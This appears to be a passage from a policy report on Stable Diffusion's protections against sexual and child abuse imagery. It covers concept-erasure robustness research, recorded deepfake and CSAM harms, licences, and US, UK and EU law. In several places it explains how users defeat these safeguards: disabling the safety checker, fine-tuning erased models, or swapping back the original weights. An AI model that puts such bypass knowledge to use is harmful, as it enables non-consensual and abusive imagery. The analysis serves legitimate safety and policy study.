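AdvUnlearn left almost no nudity in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues but was among the least stable methods here. A developer who chose a method by its results at release could therefore pick one that later users easily undo by accident. Training on Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi prompts did more damage than training on general pictures. Six of the eleven methods scored below 0.5 after training on those prompts, compared with four after general training. ESD showed the same pattern on the newer SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.

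Alam and colleagues' scores do not support all of their conclusions. They describe a "safety collapse", but their safety score treats harmful output as a percentage. If their robustness formula uses the same scale, AdvUnlearn's robustness score of 0.159 means that harmful output rose by only about 1.7 percentage points. They also give RECE's overall score as 0.608 in the text and 0.956 in the table, and only 0.956 agrees with its component scores. The ranking of the methods is more useful than the size of the scores, and Alam and colleagues also recommend using their overall score to rank methods.

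Their finding about image quality is easier to interpret. The FID score improved after further training for all eleven methods, sometimes greatly, because the training also repaired damage from the erasure. Someone who checked only whether the images looked better would not notice that the safeguard had weakened.

Researchers have tried three ways to make erasure last. Gao and colleagues simulate the later fine-tuning while they are still erasing. At each step, their program makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy briefly on the unwanted content, and then adjusts the real weights so that such training would go badly. For a short simulated training run with step size $\tau$, the quantity that their program minimises is roughly:

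$$-L_F + \tau\,\|\nabla L_F\|^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F \cdot \nabla L_R$$

$L_F$ is the model's error on the content to forget, $L_R$ is its error on the content to keep, and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the third term. The first term keeps the model bad at the unwanted content. The second makes the slope of $L_F$ shallow, so each step of relearning achieves little. The third makes the slopes of $L_F$ and $L_R$ oppose each other, so that relearning the unwanted content damages related harmless abilities. For example, a model that relearned nudity would get worse at drawing skin.

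The team says this slows relearning, not that it prevents it. The example pictures, of cartoon characters and painters' styles, come from models fine-tuned for only 100 steps, a tenth of the number ESD used for the erasure itself, so they do not show how long the resistance lasts. The deliberate damage to related abilities is also a drawback in a model that people download to adapt, since an honest user whose pictures resemble the erased content might trigger it.

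*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a hardening step that developers can add after any erasure method. It blocks the changes to the weights that are most likely to restore the erased concept's visual features. In the example shown, fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back Van Gogh's style unless the model had been hardened. This is modest evidence that the step would work for nudity, the case that matters most here, because an artist's style is a narrower target.

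The third proposal, in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), stores the safeguard in a separate LoRA. Whoever fine-tunes the model removes the LoRA first, so that the training cannot affect it, and reattaches it afterwards. This suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. On a home computer it has the same weakness as the safety checker, because the user can leave the LoRA off.

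### Copies of the original model

Better methods could make an edited model harder to change back, but even perfect, irreversible erasure would not affect copies of the original. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion 1.4 from August 2022, about seven months before ESD appeared. The original model is still available, so someone who wants explicit pictures can use it instead of defeating the erasure.

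On SAGE's download page (*SAGE*, 2026), Yousaf and colleagues tell users to load the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then replace its text encoder with the edited one. The two versions therefore differ only in the text encoder, and the safeguard is in a separate weights file that users choose to add.

A developer could avoid this problem by erasing the concept before a model's first release, when no unedited copies are in circulation. The only remaining risk would be that someone undoes the erasure. An operator who runs an edited model on its own servers avoids both problems.

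For models that are already public, erasure mainly helps people who do not want the content. An application builder who uses an edited model gets far fewer unrequested nude images, even in interfaces without a safety checker. But the builder has to know the edited version exists and choose it over the original, as users had to do with the safety guidance pipeline.

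## Recorded harms, and controls outside the software

Many of the people harmed by image models never use one. Someone else makes a sexual picture of a celebrity, an acquaintance or a child, who has no say over which program is used. Several organisations have tried to record this harm, but each counted something different. None of their published totals are broken down by software, which limits how much of the harm anyone can attribute to the missing safety checker.

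### The first deepfakes and the Stanford and Thorn report

The earliest record concerns the pornographic pictures of celebrities that 4chan users made with the leaked model in August 2022. The AI Incident Database counts the whole episode as one incident and lists the celebrities and Stability AI among the harmed parties. The entry is evidence that people misused the model in this way almost immediately, but it does not give the number of pictures or people depicted, so it cannot be used to measure how often this happened.

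In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn published a joint report on child sexual abuse material, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023). It describes how open-source developers had made generated adult content steadily more realistic, and how offenders had used the same models and techniques to depict children. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff expected pictures indistinguishable from photographs to become common "in the very near future". Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* adds that consumers were getting more powerful processors, and mentions explicit pictures that people had made without consent to harass or extort others. The causes given in the joint report are open tools, techniques that hobbyists developed for adult pornography, and cheap computing power.

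### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023. Resolver's *Generative AI is supercharging the creation of child exploitation content* summarises its first two findings. In September 2023 the IWF reported seven web addresses with suspected AI-generated material. In October it reported that users of a single dark-web forum had uploaded more than 11,000 AI-generated images over four weeks. Its analysts judged 2,978 of them, about 27%, to be criminal.

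The October number is much larger because the analysts searched a forum where offenders gather. It covers only that forum in those weeks, so it can't be scaled up to the whole internet or compared with the annual totals that the IWF published later.

Those totals count files that analysts assessed as showing realistic abuse, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The 2025 total was 8,029 images and videos, a 14% rise according to Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports to the IWF, and one report can contain many files. The British government's factsheet on new legislation, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives the IWF's count of videos and a rise of 26,385%, which implies that the IWF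 had found 13 videos the year before.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images only, by subtraction | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The published sources do not give the last row, which is correct only if the total of 8,029 includes all the videos, as its wording suggests. If so, the number of still images fell by about a third and video accounted for all of the growth. Stable Diffusion makes still images, so newer video models probably contributed more to the rise in 2025, although an offender can also use a still picture as the starting point for a video. The headline percentages range from 14% to over 26,000%, but they are all for the same year and organisation.

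The IWF's numbers also depend on what people notice. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) attributes the 2025 total to user reports and adds that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell generated pictures from photographs. Analysts may therefore have counted some generated material as real. Such counts rarely include material that offenders keep on their own computers, where open models run.

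The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material of all kinds in 2025. Of these, 491, or about one in 630, included realistic AI-generated material. That share understates the harm to a child whose likeness offenders reuse, and the number of such reports more than doubled in a year.

### How much of this comes from switching off the filter

The first celebrity deepfakes of August 2022 probably came before the official filter, so they did not result from anyone disabling it. The filter would have blocked some of the later child abuse images, and anyone using the official programs to make them had to get round it. But this was so easy that it explains little about why the material exists. Someone willing to risk prison for making such images was unlikely to be deterred by a filter that could be turned off with an option in a software library.

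Fine-tuning explains more of the recorded harm than disabling the safety checker does. According to the government's factsheet, offenders fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results at a large profit. The IWF found one anonymous web page with links to fine-tuned models of 128 named victims. Making such models requires the weights, and the safety checker does not affect training.

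The other causes of harm depend on open weights, at least when people run the models at home. Open weights let users leave out the filter and teach the model new subjects. The developers' decision to train the model on explicit pictures added to the problem, as did the abuse images that researchers later found in the training data.

Hosted services have failed too, although their operators control the whole program. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers an investigation by the European watchdog AI Forensics. It found that seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation. The 3% must refer to a larger group, since one tool in nine would be 11%. The nine popular tools are not a representative sample of the site, but an operator could have filtered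 every one of them on the server.

UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, describes how Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, also briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Users didn't have to download weights or edit a script. These cases weaken the claim that the harm comes from open release alone. They don't show that open and hosted models are equally risky, because an operator can correct a hosted service for all its users within a day, and nobody can do that for the copies of Stable Diffusion on home computers.

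Removing the filter probably did the most harm in ordinary programs, whose users got nude pictures they had not requested. None of these counts covers that harm. Removing the filter also took away a small obstacle to deliberate abuse, but the ability to make abusive pictures came from the weights and later training. No one has the data to turn this into percentages, because a finished file often doesn't reliably show which model or program made it.

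### The licence restricts purposes, not programs

The only control that Stable Diffusion's developers placed on every copy was a licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). It prohibits, among other uses, breaking any applicable law, exploiting or harming minors, harassing or defaming others, spreading false information to harm someone, and giving medical advice. It does not prohibit nudity or pornography, or require anyone to keep the safety checker. A person who switched the checker off and made nude or pornographic pictures of invented adults therefore complied with the licence, although Diffusers displayed a reminder of it.

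A sexual deepfake of a real person would usually break the licence terms, either as harassment or because it is illegal where the maker lives. Because the terms refer to applicable law, they become stricter whenever a legislature creates a new offence, so a use they allowed in 2022 may breach them in 2026 without any change to their wording.

The licence is hard to enforce. The licensors are Rombach, Esser and the other contributors, and the person shown in a deepfake is not a party to the agreement. The copyright permission is "irrevocable", and the licence has no general clause that ends it when a user breaks the rules. The developers also reserved the right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise" and to modify its output, but the files they published contain no means of doing so, and a checkpoint can run offline on a home computer. The licence includes a request that users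 make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, but the long popularity of version 1.5 suggests that this had little effect.

There appears to be no publicly reported case of the licensors suing a user over these restrictions. They would have to identify the user and show which model made the picture, and they would gain little from winning. Enforcing the terms against companies is more plausible, because a company is easier to find and has more to lose. The licence counts a hosted service as distribution, so a website that runs the model must pass the restrictions on to its customers in an enforceable form. But the website's own terms of service would usually forbid the same conduct.

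### Hosts, payment companies and newer licences

Companies that host a model have more practical ways to limit misuse than those that only license it. Stability AI filters prompts and images on its hosted services, and can warn or suspend customers. It also uses the IWF's hash list to keep known criminal images from spreading. The list cannot detect newly generated images, leaving only the output filter and the threat of suspension to deal with those.

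Sites that share models have also made promises. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), Thorn's paper on preventing child sexual abuse, names Civitai and Hugging Face alongside Stability AI on its cover, and its recommendations cover models from development through maintenance after release. Two years later, AI Forensics found almost no moderation in its survey of image tools on Hugging Face. The comparison is imperfect because that survey tested for the undressing of adults, but checking images for either problem would have required much the same systems, and most of the tools apparently had none.

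Pressure from payment companies changed Civitai's rules more than the licence had. In April 2025 the site tightened its rules on extreme sexual content, and in May it removed models of real people, in part because it needed companies that would process its payments. Its card processor still ended the service that month. Civitai had tolerated models of real people for more than two years while journalists and researchers criticised them, so the loss of income seems to have mattered more than the criticism. However, the site's managers also had upcoming laws in mind.

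Pressure from payment companies works only on a business that needs to take payments. The free archive that kept copies of deleted models did not depend on selling a virtual currency through a card network. Payment companies also answer to no court or legislature for the content rules they impose, and they can restrict lawful erotica as strictly as deepfakes.

Some newer licences deal with filtering directly. Black Forest Labs, which Rombach and other Stable Diffusion developers founded, publishes the weights of some of its FLUX models. The 2025 version of its non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 [dev] requires users to apply content filters or review the output by hand to prevent unlawful or infringing pictures. The company supplies filters, but users may choose others. Running the model with no check therefore breaks the licence, which was not true of Stable Diffusion in 2022.

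The requirement matters to companies that build products on the model and want to comply with its licence. On a private computer, it has the same limits as CreativeML, because Black Forest Labs cannot see whether a filter is running. It also does not cover the faster FLUX.1 [schnell], which Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without restrictions on use.

### American law: the person who publishes and the platform

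The Take It Down Act, which the United States passed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers both real pictures and computer-made ones, which it calls digital forgeries. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the picture shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor.

Since May 2026, platforms that host user content have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, enforces these requirements.

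The Act does not regulate the tools. Its new offence does not cover the developer of the model, the author of a LoRA that imitates a real person, or someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private. The offence applies only once a picture leaves the user's computer, which is also when the victim is first likely to learn about it.

Other federal laws cover sexual images of children, including altered pictures of real children. The law is less straightforward when the children are wholly invented. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" material made without real children, though prosecutors can still charge people over obscene images. Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, has examined how American law applies to computer-generated abuse imagery now that diffusion models can make realistic explicit pictures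 on consumer hardware. Models trained on photographs of real victims complicate the distinction between real and virtual material, because their pictures may show invented children and still derive from actual abuse.

### British law: the tool itself

Britain has gone further by making some tools illegal. AI-generated child sexual abuse images were already illegal to make or possess there, but the models that offenders had adapted to make them were not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which is broad enough to cover a checkpoint, a LoRA file or a website. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

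Several defences limit the offence:

- A person who received such a tool without asking for it is safe if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person who possessed or supplied one has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.
- An internet service that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

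Under the last of these, a site like Civitai or Hugging Face would have to act once it knew about a particular model, but would not have to inspect every upload. The offence also covers British nationals and companies acting abroad, and managers who consented to what their company did.

The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but this offence did not take effect then. In late July, the official legislation website still marked it "prospective", with no start date. According to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a legal training page from September, many of the Act's offences were still waiting for the regulations that bring them into force. Anyone relying on the offence in December 2026 should first check for a later commencement order.

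For pictures of adults, the law on users came first. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force, on 6 February 2026, an offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to create one. The offence applies even if nobody publishes the picture, which makes it stricter than the American law. It covers both people who run Stable Diffusion at home and customers who commission images.

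Further offences apply to makers and suppliers of "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on these offences in October. Parliament also decided that platforms must take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) described platforms as already under this duty in April, though much of the Act depended on later regulations.

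### The European ban of December 2026

The European Union's ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that day in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It extends the list of practices prohibited by the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, to AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and to systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

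The important question for open models is when the law holds a provider, the person or company that puts a system on the market, responsible for what others make with it. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains two cases in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation:

1. The provider intended the system to produce the prohibited material.
2. The provider did not intend it, but the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

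Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, refusing requests, filtering output and detecting abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce it. The assessment must also consider foreseeable ways to bypass them that need no "significant technical modification".

The 2022 Stable Diffusion release would have had difficulty meeting this test. Its makers could foresee sexual pictures of real people, and the safety checker stopped only part of the sexual output. Users could switch the checker off with a small edit, and later with a documented option, neither of which looks like a significant technical modification. The test is harder to apply to a model whose developers filtered sexual content out of the training data and erased the concept from the model before release. Training a LoRA to restore that content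 is arguably a significant modification, but downloading one that someone else trained takes a few minutes, and the recital does not specify which of the two acts counts.

It is also unclear whether a set of weights is an "AI system". The AI Act treats models as components that become systems once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A ready-made undressing website clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a LoRA file on a sharing site does, although the file may be what makes the prohibited picture possible. An open licence alone does not protect a provider, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover prohibited practices. Corrective measures after a reported misuse need only be reasonable for the system in question, and the recital mentions open-source release as a relevant circumstance.

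Among users, the ban applies to deployers who use a system to make the prohibited material, including those who bypass its safeguards. It does not cover accidental results or lawful uses of a poorly protected system. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The ban therefore covers a studio that sells deepfakes, but national criminal law governs a hobbyist who makes one at home.

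The ban does not cover all the conduct that prompted it. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and the recital expressly excludes partial nudity that shows neither. The bikini pictures of Ebba Busch would probably fall outside it, as would cartoons and pictures of people who do not exist, though the separate rule on child abuse material has its own definition.

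Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep apps that generate such images off their services. It also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may settle how the rules apply to model weights.

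Under a related duty that took effect the same day, providers whose generative systems were on the European market before August 2026 must mark their output as machine-made in a form that software can read (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). CompVis' script did this voluntarily in 2022 with an invisible watermark, but other programs dropped the step.

The following table shows whom each of these laws binds.

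| Law | User | Host or platform | Developer or tool maker | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | If they publish or threaten to publish | Must remove within 48 hours of a valid request | Not covered | In force; removal duty since May |
| UK offence of creating intimate images of adults | If they create or request one | Not the target | Not the target | In force since 6 February |
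| UK offence on child abuse image generators | If they possess one | Liable if it knows and does not act | If they make, adapt or supply one | Passed in April; no starting date by late July |
| EU ban | If they use a system professionally for this purpose | Mainly through separate rules on online platforms | If the purpose is prohibited or the safeguards are inadequate | Applies since 2 December |

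### Objections and replies

Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology opposed the Take It Down Act's removal procedure. They feared that people would use it against lawful pictures, including journalism and satire, because 48 hours leave a platform little time to check a claim and deleting everything is safer. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith but has no comparable penalty for false requests. The groups were also concerned about encrypted services, which cannot read their users' messages.

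Supporters reply that a sexual deepfake does most of its damage in the first days, when a slow procedure is useless to the victim. The criminal part of the Act also makes an exception for matters of public concern. The critics' objection still holds, because the removal procedure, where most disputes will arise, has no such exception. A penalty for knowingly false requests would have answered much of the objection without slowing down genuine ones.

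In the recitals, European Union lawmakers acknowledge that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but they defend the interference as closely tailored. The ban applies only to realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented, and it requires only reasonable safeguards from providers of general systems. Adults can still make erotic art with Stable Diffusion, and satirists can still draw a cartoon of a naked politician.

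People who publish open models object to being held responsible for what strangers do with them. A general image model is like a camera in this respect, and a volunteer who releases one cannot monitor how it is used. The British factsheet says the new offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The statute supports this because it requires the tool to have been made or adapted for that use. However, the factsheet does not bind a court, and the phrase "facilitating the creation" is less precise. The defence of not knowing covers possession and supply but not making.

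A more concrete worry is that these laws could hinder research. Outsiders discovered the gaps in Stable Diffusion's filter by examining it without permission, and Stability AI argues that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". The British offence has no general research defence for independent researchers who want to examine models that offenders have adapted. Its defences cover crime prevention, the security services and the regulator Ofcom, though the government can authorise other organisations to test such tools under a separate power. The European rule allows testing of whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law provides the relevant defence.

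Some critics doubt that any of this can work when the weights are already on so many computers, and they are right about the existing copies. The European ban also had a discouraging start. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible when the ban took effect, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

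Most people who want a fake nude picture of someone they know use a website or app that has already assembled the program and LoRA for them. Such services need hosting, search results, advertising and payments. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human-rights organisation Witness therefore wants regulators to look at app stores, platforms and payment services as well as the tools. The law will not stop a determined user with a good graphics card, but it can make these services harder to find and riskier to run.
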